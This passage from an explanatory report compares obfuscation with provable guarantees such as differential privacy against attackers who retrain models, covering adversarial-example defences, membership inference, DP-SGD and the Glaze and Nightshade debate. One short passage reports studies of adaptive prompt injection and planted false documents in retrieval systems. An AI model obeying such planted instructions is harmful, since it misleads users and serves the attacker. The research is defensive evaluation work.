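# Obfuscation and provable guarantees as defences against attackers that learn and retrain

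## What is being defended, and what an attacker gains by retraining

Obfuscation and provable guarantees are two ways of keeping information from someone who trains a machine-learning model to extract it. Obfuscation makes extraction harder, for example by adding noise to a signal or slightly changing the pixels of a photograph, but puts no proven limit on what an attacker could recover. A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof that no attacker who fits stated assumptions can exceed a given success rate. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both often add randomness and either may defeat every attack its designer tries.

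In several fields, one party releases data, or leaks it unintentionally, and another trains a model on it. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) considers people who post pictures of themselves online and a company that scrapes the pictures, sorts them by name and trains a facial recognition model on them. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studies a forger who trains an existing image generator further on an artist's online portfolio so that it produces new pictures in that artist's style. The leak can also be physical, as when a chip draws more power for some computations than for others. Sometimes the released data is itself a model, and the attacker wants to know what data it was trained on. In all these cases the attacker can train after the release,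 on data that already carries the defence, and so has a chance to learn what the defence does.

### The vocabulary

Lowering your voice to read out a card number on a train is obfuscation. It makes a listener's job harder, but how much harder depends on the listener. A shuffled deck carries a guarantee. If the shuffle was fair and nobody peeked, no guesser, however clever, can expect to name the top card more than one time in 52. The guarantee depends on both conditions, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who breaks either one. Privacy researchers, including Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, often use "empirical" or "heuristic" defence for what this report calls obfuscation.

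A side channel is an unintended signal, such as power use or the timing of network packets, that reveals what a system is processing. A household's electricity meter reading is one, since a neighbour who sees it can tell when the family has gone on holiday. Membership inference is an attack that guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

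A surrogate model is a substitute for a model that one side cannot see. Fawkes, an open-source tool for people who post photographs, uses known facial recognition models as surrogates for an unknown one. It adds a perturbation to each picture, a small change that people barely notice but that is computed to mislead the surrogates. The perturbation may not work on the unknown model if that model reacts differently.

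A static evaluation tests a defence against attacks chosen before the defence existed, for example by running a new spam filter on last year's spam. An adaptive evaluation lets the attacker study the defence first and change strategy, usually by retraining on defended data. For a spam filter, this could mean giving a spammer the filter's rules and a week to adapt. Adaptive evaluation reflects Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is known.

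Below, the attacker is always the party that trains a model to extract what somebody else wants hidden, whatever the original paper calls it. Several papers on face and art protection use "attacker" and "defender" the other way round. The tools they describe work by data poisoning, in which somebody adds altered examples to a training set to spoil the resulting model, and the literature on poisoning calls the person who alters the data the attacker. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore call the photographed user the attacker and the company the defender, though they remark that it is the company that intends to breach the user's privacy. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) presents its method as an attack but suggests that social media sites use it to protect their users' pictures from scraping. Hönig and colleagues use "artist" and "forger" instead.

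### A secret bit, hidden three ways

Suppose a device holds one secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and emits a reading that depends on it. An attacker who ignores the reading guesses right half the time. How much better can the attacker do by using the reading?

Take a fixed relabelling first: the device emits 1 when the bit is 0, and 0 when the bit is 1. An attacker whose model learned on ordinary devices takes the readings at face value and is wrong every time, so a static evaluation would report 0% accuracy and perfect protection. Then the attacker gets hold of one relabelled reading whose true bit is known. That single example settles the rule, and from then on accuracy is 100%. Richer data allow more elaborate rules, which take more examples to learn, but short of real encryption that is a cost to the attacker and not a limit. Things would be different if the device tossed a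 fresh coin each time to decide whether to flip the bit, and told nobody how it fell. The readings would then carry no information, and no amount of training would help. (Nor would they be of use to anyone else, unless the result of the toss reached the intended recipient by another route.)

Now let the device emit the bit plus fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best rule is to guess 1 whenever the reading exceeds one half. This succeeds with probability Φ(0.5/10) = Φ(0.05), or about 52%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An attacker can learn the threshold by training on labelled readings but gains very little, because no model of any size can exceed about 52% accuracy on a single reading.

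Repeated readings break the scheme. If the bit stays the same while the noise changes, the average of n readings has noise of standard deviation 10/√n, and the attacker succeeds with probability Φ(√n/20). That probability is 69% for a hundred readings and Φ(5) for ten thousand, which is an error rate of about one in 3.5 million. Real releases often contain this repetition already, since a power trace or a photograph consists of thousands of numbers, many of which may depend on the same secret. In that case retraining does help the attacker, because a model can learn which numbers to combine and how.

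The last scheme is randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions. The device reports the true bit with probability 3/4 and the opposite bit with probability 1/4. An attacker who sees one report can do no better than believe it, and is right 75% of the time. This limit holds for any model and any amount of computing power, because a report of 1 is exactly three times as likely when the bit is 1 as when it is 0, and no processing of the report changes that ratio. An attacker who already leaned one way may end up more than 75% sure, but the report multiplies the odds by three at most. Differential privacy, the best-known guarantee in machine learning, limits the same kind of ratio for one record in a dataset. If the device reports the same bit repeatedly, drawing at random again each time, k reports can multiply the odds by as much as 3 to the power k. An attacker who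 goes with the majority is right 84% of the time after three reports and about 97% after eleven.

Noise and randomised response both put a provable ceiling on the attacker's accuracy, so classing only randomised response as a guarantee would be wrong. After one reading, the ceiling is 52% for the noise and 75% for randomised response. After a hundred, the noise still limits the attacker to 69%, while a hundred fresh randomised responses reveal the bit almost surely. A device that adds fresh noise to each answer eventually loses all protection if it can be queried without limit, and so does a respondent who answers the same question every day with a fresh draw. A respondent who draws once and repeats that answer keeps the 75% ceiling. A provable guarantee of lasting protection must therefore cover both the mechanism and a limit on its use.

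The example raises three questions about any defence of this family. The first is whether the transformation is fixed, since an attacker with examples can usually learn a fixed one. The second is how many observations of the same secret the attacker will get, since fresh randomness that hides the secret in each observation may not hide it in their average. The third is whether the claimed bound covers every attacker or only those somebody tried. The static evaluation's 0% for the fixed relabelling was correct, but it applied to only one attacker.

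### What static evaluations missed

Researchers learned to distrust static evaluation largely from work on image classifiers. There the attacker has a different aim, which is to make the classifier get an image wrong by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Attackers usually find such a change by following the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the model's error. Many defences made the gradient useless, so they too worked by hiding something. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. None had a proof, and all had been tested on the assumption that the attacker has full access to the model. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and attacks designed to overcome this defeated six of them completely and the other partly.

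One of the seven defences works like the noisy device, resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they said an attack covering more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack over the whole distribution of random choices, much as one averages noisy readings, and reduced accuracy to zero.

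The two defences that did not rely on obscured gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. The better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack. Neither had a proof, so a defence without one does not necessarily fail. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues counted adversarial training among the three classes of defence against such images that have held up. The other two, randomised smoothing and formal verification, come with proofs. All three reduce accuracy and take extra computing time.

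Testing practice improved quickly after 2018, but not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a comparison model without the defence. Designers had commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence instead of working out how to beat their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate across the field, though they did report every defence they had initially picked. When an adaptive attack fails, it may only mean that the person adapting it did not try hard enough, and Tramèr and colleagues hold that this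 work cannot be automated.

Defences for language models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures it for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. Averaged over the defences tested on one small open model, the best fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. The gap was smaller on a second model, at 11.5 percentage points.

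Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, found a much wider gap between fixed and adaptive attacks when they tested their own defence, a three-layer filter for systems that look up documents before answering. Against a fixed attack, the filter cut the success rate of planted false documents from 79% to 1%. Against an attacker who knew the design, the success rate was 62%, compared with 56% with no defence. This attacker did no optimisation and changed only how the documents were formatted. Adaptive attackers vary widely in what they know and can do, so a defence that survives one may fail against a better-equipped one. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, the attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and gets ten rounds of queries.

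A membership inference case shows what such an attacker can still find after a defence is applied. A tokenizer splits text into pieces before a language model reads it, and its vocabulary can reveal which websites supplied the text it learned from. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, tested a defence that deletes the most revealing pieces. They scored attackers by the probability of ranking a site that was in the data above one that was not, so guessing scores 0.5. An attacker unaware of the deletion scored 0.548, close to guessing, but one who adapted scored 0.694, because the deletion changes how text from those sites is split. Adaptive attackers still scored about 0.71 against a second defence, which shuffled the order in which the tokenizer had built its vocabulary. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the order never having carried much of the signal.

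## The case for provable guarantees

So many defences have been broken that some researchers trust only a bound that covers every attacker. Carlini (2020) made this case in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, after helping to break InstaHide, a scheme meant to let people train models on private images without exposing them. InstaHide blends each private image with several others and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. Its designers called the result private but never defined the word, so for four months nobody could show that they were wrong. Then they published a challenge dataset, and Carlini's group solved it the following week. The main attack took about 12 hours on a graphics processor that costs less than $20 to rent for that long. When the senior designer replied that InstaHide was never intended to be as strong as mission-critical encryption, Carlini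 answered that "no algorithm should be designed to only offer 'some' security".

InstaHide's designers proved that some dataset exists whose encoding is hard to reverse, which could be true even if every real photograph were easy to recover. A proof of differential privacy, by contrast, covers all datasets. Having a proof is therefore not enough, because it also matters which data and attackers the proof covers. Carlini also grants that widely used ciphers such as AES have no proof of security, but defends them because their designers kept them as simple as possible so that others could analyse them. On this view, a scheme without a proof can earn trust, but only if it makes a precise claim and is simple enough for people to attack it properly.

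A second argument is that a defence can protect most people and still expose a few. Aerni and colleagues write that "privacy is not an average-case metric". Their deliberately absurd example is a defence called "name and shame", which announces whether one particular person is in the dataset and reveals nothing about anybody else. In a test averaged over 50,000 records, the attacker's true positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) could exceed the false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly accused) by at most 0.002 percentage points. The defence would pass even though the named person would have no privacy. Dwork and Roth (2014) discuss the same reasoning in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, under the heading "just a few". They accept that a society might decide to sacrifice a few people's privacy for a large benefit, but point out that unusual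 people may be the ones who need privacy most.

### The definition

Differential privacy is the standard example of a bound that meets both objections. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an update of their 2006 paper, start from a trusted party who holds a database and wants to publish something computed from it. In the form that machine learning mostly uses, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

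Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M is whatever the data holder runs before publishing, such as a training run that outputs a model. D and D′ are two versions of the data, one with your record and one without it, and either version can be D. S is any set of possible outputs, such as all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that you were in the data. The probabilities come only from M's random draws. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how typical the data are or what the attacker believed beforehand.

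Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0 they are equal, and the output carries no information about any record. At ε = 0.1 one can be about 10% larger than the other, and at ε = 1 it can be about 2.7 times as large. The randomised response in the previous section has a ratio of 3, so its ε is about 1.1.

Delta is an allowance for rare failures. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe it as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee may break, and prefer it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. A lecture from OpenDP, a project that builds open-source privacy software, shows why it has to be much smaller. A hospital with 10,000 patients could pick one at random, publish that patient's whole file, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. Dwork and colleagues reject this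 approach, which they call a "lottery" philosophy. Adding Gaussian noise makes some δ hard to avoid, however, because the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit in the tails of the bell curve.

The definition excludes both of the bad defences described so far. "Name and shame" always gives one answer when its target is present and the opposite answer when the target is absent, so it satisfies the inequality only at δ = 1, where every procedure satisfies it. The fixed relabelling fails because it is deterministic, and Dwork and colleagues note that a deterministic procedure qualifies only if it ignores the data.

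### Why retraining cannot defeat it

Suppose an attacker trains a model of any size, for any length of time, on the published output. The result is a program that reads the output and answers "in" or "out". The outputs for which it answers "in" form a set S, and the definition covers every such set, so training can only find a better S. If the program makes random choices, the inequality holds for each fixed outcome of those choices, and therefore also holds on average. Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the data, is differentially private with the same ε and δ, which is known as the post-processing property.

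In the strong membership inference attack that Aerni and colleagues use, the attacker trains dozens of models, some with the target record and some without, and learns how the record's score differs between the two groups. The attacker then checks which group the published model resembles. This is adaptive retraining, since the attacker can run the defender's own procedure repeatedly. The attack may get close to the bound but cannot exceed it. As with randomised response, neither more computing power nor a new learning method would change that, though either could defeat an obfuscation.

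Side knowledge doesn't help the attacker exceed the bound. Netflix published viewing records without names, and researchers identified some subscribers by matching the records with reviews on the Internet Movie Database. Anyone who relies on removing names has to guess which other databases exist or will exist. With differential privacy the data holder doesn't have to guess, because the inequality holds for every pair D and D′, including when the attacker knows every record but one. Abadi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training method, has the finished model's parameters and can even choose the other records. This seems to fully satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, since only the random draws have to stay secret.

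Repeated releases weaken the protection, but at a known rate. If two hospitals have treated the same patient and each publishes statistics with ε = 0.5, the two publications together satisfy ε = 1, because the probability ratios multiply and so the exponents add. In general, k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (kε, kδ), provided each uses fresh noise. This holds even if the attacker picks each question after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of differential privacy.

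Adding up the ε of each release usually overstates the total privacy loss. For 100 releases at ε = 0.1, the sum is 10, but a sharper theorem gives about 5.85 if δ is allowed to rise by one in 100,000. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) works out exactly how fast the guarantee weakens as releases accumulate, and constructs a series of releases that reaches this rate. With such a rule, a data holder can fix a total ε in advance and stop answering once the releases have used it up. The noisy device in the previous section had no such limit on use.

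I think composition is the best argument for provable guarantees, because the problem it addresses also affects techniques other than differential privacy. Dwork and Roth describe a "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery", which holds that giving too many overly accurate answers destroys privacy under any technique. For example, someone who asks how many people in a database carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X carry it, learns X's status from two totals that each seem harmless. The law also applies to a data holder who relies on obfuscation, but they have no way to tell how much protection remains.

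### The limit on membership inference

The definition turns into a limit on membership inference in one step. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker answers "in". If the record really was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attacker's true positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability of landing in S is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

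true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

*That which we call private* (2019) states the bound in this form. Kairouz and colleagues prove the stronger result that limits of this kind, applied to both types of error and to all neighbouring datasets, are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. One could therefore define it as a limit on how well anybody can guess which of two neighbouring datasets produced an output.

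An attacker who wants to be nearly sure before accusing anyone might tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1%. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members, compared with 0.1% by pure guessing. The formula stops limiting this attacker once ε exceeds about 6.9. With ε = 8, for example, e^ε is 2,981 and the formula allows a true positive rate of 298%. The companion inequality, which comes from swapping D and D′ and looking at the outputs outside S, still applies at ε = 8, but it only keeps the true positive rate below 99.97%.

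Many procedures satisfy the same pair (ε, δ), and some are far more private than others, so a procedure with ε = 8 doesn't necessarily leak nearly everything. For Gaussian noise, one can instead calculate the exact limit at each false positive rate. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) provides the conversion used for the last column below, which assumes δ = 0.00001.

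| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives, from the formula | The same, for Gaussian noise with that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no limit | about 8% |

Gomez and colleagues found the same gap in a real training run on images with ε = 8. At a false positive rate of 10%, the (ε, δ) pair alone could not rule out an attacker identifying more than 99.9% of members, while the full calculation put the limit at 61%. They want researchers to stop reporting ε at a fixed δ as the standard summary of such runs.

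The 2020 US census is a more extreme case, with a published ε of 19.61 for the data used to redraw electoral districts. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that this figure by itself hardly restricts an attacker. The Census Bureau derived it from a much stronger guarantee, equivalent to an ε of about 4.25 at a false positive rate of 1%. That still allows a true positive rate of up to 70%. The published ε is large partly because it summarises the guarantee poorly and partly because the guarantee itself is weak.

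### One step of private training

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The computer takes a batch of examples and calculates each one's gradient, the change to the parameters that would raise the model's error on that example fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so a detectable effect on the model. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues developed, changes the step so that no single example can have such an effect.

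Suppose there are 10,000 records. The computer includes each one in the batch with a probability of 1%, so a batch has about 100. It calculates a separate gradient for each record, then clips any gradient longer than a threshold C, say 1, by shrinking it to length C without changing its direction. It adds up the resulting gradients, adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is a multiple of C, say 4C, and divides by 100 to get a noisy average. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction to that average.

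For privacy, each example's gradient has to be clipped before the gradients are averaged. Engineers often clip gradients for other reasons, and then clipping the average is usually enough. But an example whose gradient has length 5,000 would dominate an average with a hundred ordinary gradients, and clipping that average would still leave it pointing in that example's direction. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, explains that clipping each example's gradient limits that example's influence, and that adding noise in proportion to the clipping threshold hides the influence that remains. However, computing a separate gradient for each example is slow, and the noise makes the model less accurate.

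With these numbers, an attacker who sees the noisy sum and knows all the other gradients in the batch can subtract them, leaving either pure noise or noise plus a shift of length at most 1. This is the noisy bit from the previous section with a standard deviation of 4, and the attacker guesses right with probability Φ(0.5/4), about 55%. Over 10,000 steps, the record enters about 100 batches. An attacker who knew which batches those were could combine their noisy sums and guess right 89% of the time. But the computer draws the batches secretly, so the attacker must find about a hundred faint shifts among 10,000 noisy sums.

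Abadi and colleagues calculate that a run with these settings satisfies ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 0.00001. An attacker who starts at even odds on whether a record was in the training data can therefore reach at most about 78% confidence. The best composition theorem available before their work gave ε ≈ 9.34 for the same run. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new figure limits the attacker to identifying 0.35% of the training records, while the old one gives no useful limit. The model and the noise are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from better accounting. Publishing the finished model or training it further, even if the attacker does the training, is post-processing and doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody uses the private records again.

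The proof has to match the program. Abadi and colleagues assume that each record enters a batch independently, but they mention that in practice people shuffle the data and cut it into batches for efficiency, which is a different procedure. An error in the code or in the choice of random numbers can also void the guarantee, even if the theorem is correct. NIST has published guidelines on evaluating differential privacy claims, partly because customers may otherwise struggle to judge what a software vendor's guarantee means.

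### What the guarantee does not promise

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the result of a study. Dwork and Roth express it as a promise to the person whose data would be used: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". Taken alone, the quotation overstates the guarantee, because a study's findings can still affect someone who took part. Suppose an insurer knows that Alice smokes, and a differentially private study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease. The insurer may now raise her premiums, but it would have done so whether or not Alice took part, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her. Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population, even unwelcome ones that apply to Alice, and learning such facts is normally the purpose of the study.

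Even for a single record, what the guarantee hides depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Most software counts two datasets as neighbours when one has an extra record, which protects the fact that a person is in the data. Often that fact is no secret and the worry is about what the record contains, such as a diagnosis. The relevant neighbours are then two datasets in which the same person has different diagnoses. Getting from one to the other takes a removal and an addition, so the general rule doubles ε. An advertised ε of 1 becomes 2, and the limit on an attacker's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives rises from 0.27% to 0.74%. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) built attacks to test whether the difference matters in practice. Their attacks extracted more than the advertised figure allowed but no more than the figure for replaced records,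 so the theorem held.

A similar problem arises when one person contributes many records. The ε for someone with ten photographs in a training set can be as much as ten times the ε for each photograph, unless the data holder counts all ten as one record from the start.

The most serious restriction is that the release must still be useful after noise is added. A count over thousands of people can tolerate noise, as can a trained model or the timing of network traffic with some loss of performance, but a photograph that friends are supposed to recognise cannot. Suppose Alice ran her pictures through a differentially private procedure before posting them, with any two photographs, of anyone, counting as neighbours. The bound would then apply to everyone who looks at the result, including her friends. With ε = 1, friends who mistake a stranger's picture for Alice's 1% of the time could recognise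 at most 2.7% of her own. For them to recognise 95%, ε would have to be at least 4.5, and the guarantee would then allow a company's facial recognition model to do equally well.

Training with DP-SGD, which adds noise during training, would limit what the company's finished model reveals about any one picture. But the company is the attacker here and has no reason to add noise to protect Alice. That leaves her with tools such as Fawkes, and no theorem guarantees that their perturbations will still mislead the company's model after it retrains.

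## The case for imperfect protection

The people who build such tools accept that nobody can prove the tools will keep working, but think artists should use them anyway. The University of Chicago group behind Glaze makes the fullest case for this view. Glaze is a free program that slightly alters an artwork so that a model trained on it learns a different style. From a realistic charcoal portrait, for instance, the model may learn a style like Jackson Pollock's. In 2024 Hönig and colleagues showed that forgers could get round Glaze and two similar tools. The Glaze team (2024) thanked them and announced an updated version, but rejected their conclusion.

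The team wrote that "security is an ongoing battle". Virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters carry no guarantee against future attacks either, but they are still very useful. Copying harms artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before somebody breaks it. Its makers can then repair it, and artists can treat their pictures again. The team somewhat overstated its critics' position when it took them to be saying that imperfect protection is worse than none. Hönig and colleagues warn that an insecure tool may leave artists worse off, and want very strong evidence before anyone publicises one widely.

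A spam filter that stops 95 messages in 100 is worth having because the reader can delete each of the other five in a few seconds. Glaze could help an artist in the same way if the harm grows with the number of people who copy the artist's style. But if five forgers in 100 succeed and one of them puts the resulting model online, the other 95 can download it. The comparison with spam filters is therefore not enough to support the Glaze team's case, which rests on three claims: that most attackers don't adapt, that adapting costs them money or makes their copies worse, and that delaying them is useful.

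### Most attackers do not adapt

Shawn Shan, the lead student on the project, said in *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* (ABC News, 2024) that there are many ways to bypass a firewall, yet most people use one because it stops "a good amount" of attacks. The Glaze team expects that forgers will often be home users, who may never have heard of Glaze and may pick another artist if the results look wrong. The team also expects its tools to help against small AI companies outside the United States, which may ignore lawsuits and regulations that bind the large ones.

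The claim holds only if a forger has to know about the defence to get past it. Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze lost much of its effect when they used a standard training script instead of the one its designers had tested, before they had tried to circumvent it. A forger could get past Glaze the same way by accident. The claim also holds only if the skill to adapt stays with the few people who have it. Once somebody has written a program that removes a perturbation, other forgers only need to run it.

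Neither the Glaze team nor its critics say what share of forgers adapt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey protective perturbations for images in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* and broadly favour them. They argue that the approach will last because a decade of new model designs has not removed models' sensitivity to changes that people can't see. But they found that researchers still test most of these protections against static or weakly adaptive attackers, and that evidence from outside controlled benchmarks is scarce. Their argument gives some reason to expect that new tools will keep appearing after old ones fail, but less reason to expect that a picture posted today will stay protected, because it keeps the perturbation it was posted with.

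### Adapting costs money or quality

The Glaze team argues that a forger who removes the perturbation also damages the picture. The removal method that worked best for Hönig and colleagues replaces many of the original pixels with a model's predictions, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's detail. The Glaze team found the damage worst on faces, textured art and high-contrast work. Smooth, flat styles lose less detail and are therefore easier to copy.

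This defence depends on nobody being able to separate the perturbation from the style. But a perturbation has to be faint enough for viewers to overlook, so a forger needs to preserve only the visible picture. In the user study by Hönig and colleagues, viewers often preferred copies made from cleaned pictures to copies made from unprotected ones. Defenders can easily underestimate an attack when they rebuild it themselves. The Glaze team first tested this one with its own version of the code, and later added a note that the critics' version produced better images.

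The financial argument concerns Nightshade, a companion tool aimed at companies that train general image models. Its perturbations cause a model to misidentify what a picture shows. MediaNama (2024) reports the developers' claim that a model trained on enough altered pictures of cows comes to associate cows with leather handles and zipped side pockets. The team's aim, quoted by DailyAI, is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that buying a licence becomes a realistic alternative. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Ben Zhao, one of the computer scientists who started the project, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge.

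Deterrence can work even if the company detects every altered picture, because throwing those pictures away is what the artists wanted it to do. The argument fails only if cleaning the pictures, or training on them anyway, costs less than licensing them.

Suppose a company wants a million pictures and a licence for each costs $1. If finding and repairing the altered ones costs $2 for every picture in the collection, licences are cheaper. But if the company can build a detector and cleaner for $100,000 and run it for a tenth of a cent per picture, the total is $101,000, and it has little financial reason to pay artists $1 million. If each new version of Nightshade forced it to start again, it would have to build ten such programs before licences became cheaper. The deterrence argument therefore holds only if the cost keeps recurring. LightShed, a research program presented in 2025, is evidence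 against a recurring cost, since it detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge (2025), and could also remove them.

Deterrence also depends on how many artists take part. A single altered picture among a million will hardly affect a model, so an artist who uses Nightshade accepts some visible damage to the work for a benefit that comes only if many others do the same.

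There is some evidence that refusing access can lead to payment. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, including Shan and Zhao, 2024) examined how popular websites use robots.txt, a file that asks automated crawlers to stay away. More than 10% of the sites explicitly excluded AI crawlers after companies announced them, and some later lifted the ban, in several cases probably because they had signed licensing deals. However, these were large sites with a lot to sell, and they withheld their content without perturbing it. It is unknown whether thousands of separate illustrators could get the same result with Nightshade.

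The same study helps show where Nightshade might be needed. When Liu and colleagues tested AI crawlers on their own sites, those of most large companies obeyed robots.txt, but ByteDance's did not. The file only asks crawlers to stay away, so it can't stop one that ignores the request. Many artists can't even make the request, because 59% of the 203 professionals in the survey had never heard of robots.txt, and some website hosts give their customers no control over it.

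### Delay has value

On its website, the Glaze team calls the tool "a necessary first step" and "not a permanent solution". The team hopes it will protect artists until laws and regulations catch up, which could take years. This makes sense for someone who lives on commissions. Copying costs them income every month, so if Glaze prevents it for a year, they keep that year's income even if someone later breaks the tool.

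Delaying an attacker helps much less when the harm comes from a secret getting out. If a defence keeps a patient's diagnosis hidden for a year and then fails, the diagnosis is still true and the patient may have decades left to live with the exposure. An argument for delay that works for an illustrator's income therefore doesn't apply to medical records or most of the data that differential privacy protects.

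Even the illustrator needs the tool to work for some time. Glaze came out in March 2023, other researchers published an attack late that year, and Hönig and colleagues published another in June 2024. These dates suggest a delay of months or more, but Hönig and colleagues used only techniques that existed before the tools did, so a determined forger might have faced almost no delay. Updates also extend protection less than they do for a spam filter, because an updated filter checks every later message, including messages of an old type, while a new version of Glaze does not protect copies that a forger has already downloaded.

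The other assumption is that better protection will arrive. Against companies that train on scraped pictures, it partly has. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and to respect machine-readable copyright reservations, though several lawsuits by creators were still pending in August 2026. The outlook for protection against style copying is worse. Copyright protects a particular work but not its style, as legal analysts pointed out when people began generating pictures in the manner of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. Artists who use Glaze to gain time may therefore never get a law that protects their style.

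### A false sense of security

The main objection is that a weak tool can leave artists worse off than if they had no tool and were careful. Hönig and colleagues argue that artists may publish work they would otherwise have withheld because they believe Glaze or a similar program makes it safe. The LightShed team made the same charge in *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security '25* (TU Darmstadt, 2025), writing that Glaze and Nightshade "offer only a false sense of protection".

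Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much more people publish. Take an illustrator who would post 10 pictures without Glaze and 30 with it, and suppose harm is proportional to the number of pictures multiplied by the number of forgers who can use them. The illustrator is better off with Glaze as long as fewer than a third of forgers get past it. If the illustrator would post only 12 pictures with Glaze, it would help as long as fewer than five-sixths of forgers got past it.

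Style copying doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pictures available, though, because a forger needs only a small set. Hönig and colleagues used 18 per artist. An illustrator with hundreds of unprotected pictures online has already exposed the style, and Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Glaze* that forgers can copy such artists from their older work alone. The tool can't help these artists much, or do them much harm by making them careless. The stakes are higher for a newcomer, or for someone developing a new style, who might hold back enough work to leave a forger with too few pictures.

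Artists who keep their work offline can also lose commissions, because few people will hire an illustrator whose work they can't see. "Artists need a way to be able to exist online", said Karla Ortiz, the painter who first used Glaze publicly. If artists would realistically post their pictures unprotected otherwise, the objection to imperfect protection is much weaker.

The Glaze team replies that most or all artists know the risks and understand that they are in a continuing contest, and that its critics underestimate artists' resilience. The team lists known attacks on its website and asks people in the Nightshade user guide to read about the tool's limitations before they start. Shan has also said that artists shouldn't "blindly trust" either program. These warnings are to the team's credit, but it also says on the website that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture won't break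 Glaze, because it is "not brittle". A reader who stops there could become too confident. Reading everything might not be enough either, since Hönig and colleagues found that protection varied greatly between artists and that the tools gave users no way to check their own case.

The little evidence on artists' behaviour doesn't suggest widespread complacency. Of the 203 artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 169 had done something to protect their work from AI. Of those, 71% used Glaze, and other common measures were posting less and posting at lower resolution. Most of the artists surveyed also doubted that AI companies would respect robots.txt. Renato Roldan, an artist, told ABC News that he runs his work through Glaze and was also more hesitant to update his portfolio than before. However, Scientific American reports that cloaking tools have given some artists "peace of mind", the feeling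 that Hönig and colleagues worry about.

The survey can't show what Glaze users would have posted without Glaze. Neither Hönig and colleagues nor the Glaze team offer behavioural data to support the warning or the reply. A proper test would give Glaze to some artists but not others, then compare what the two groups publish.

### Ciphers without proofs

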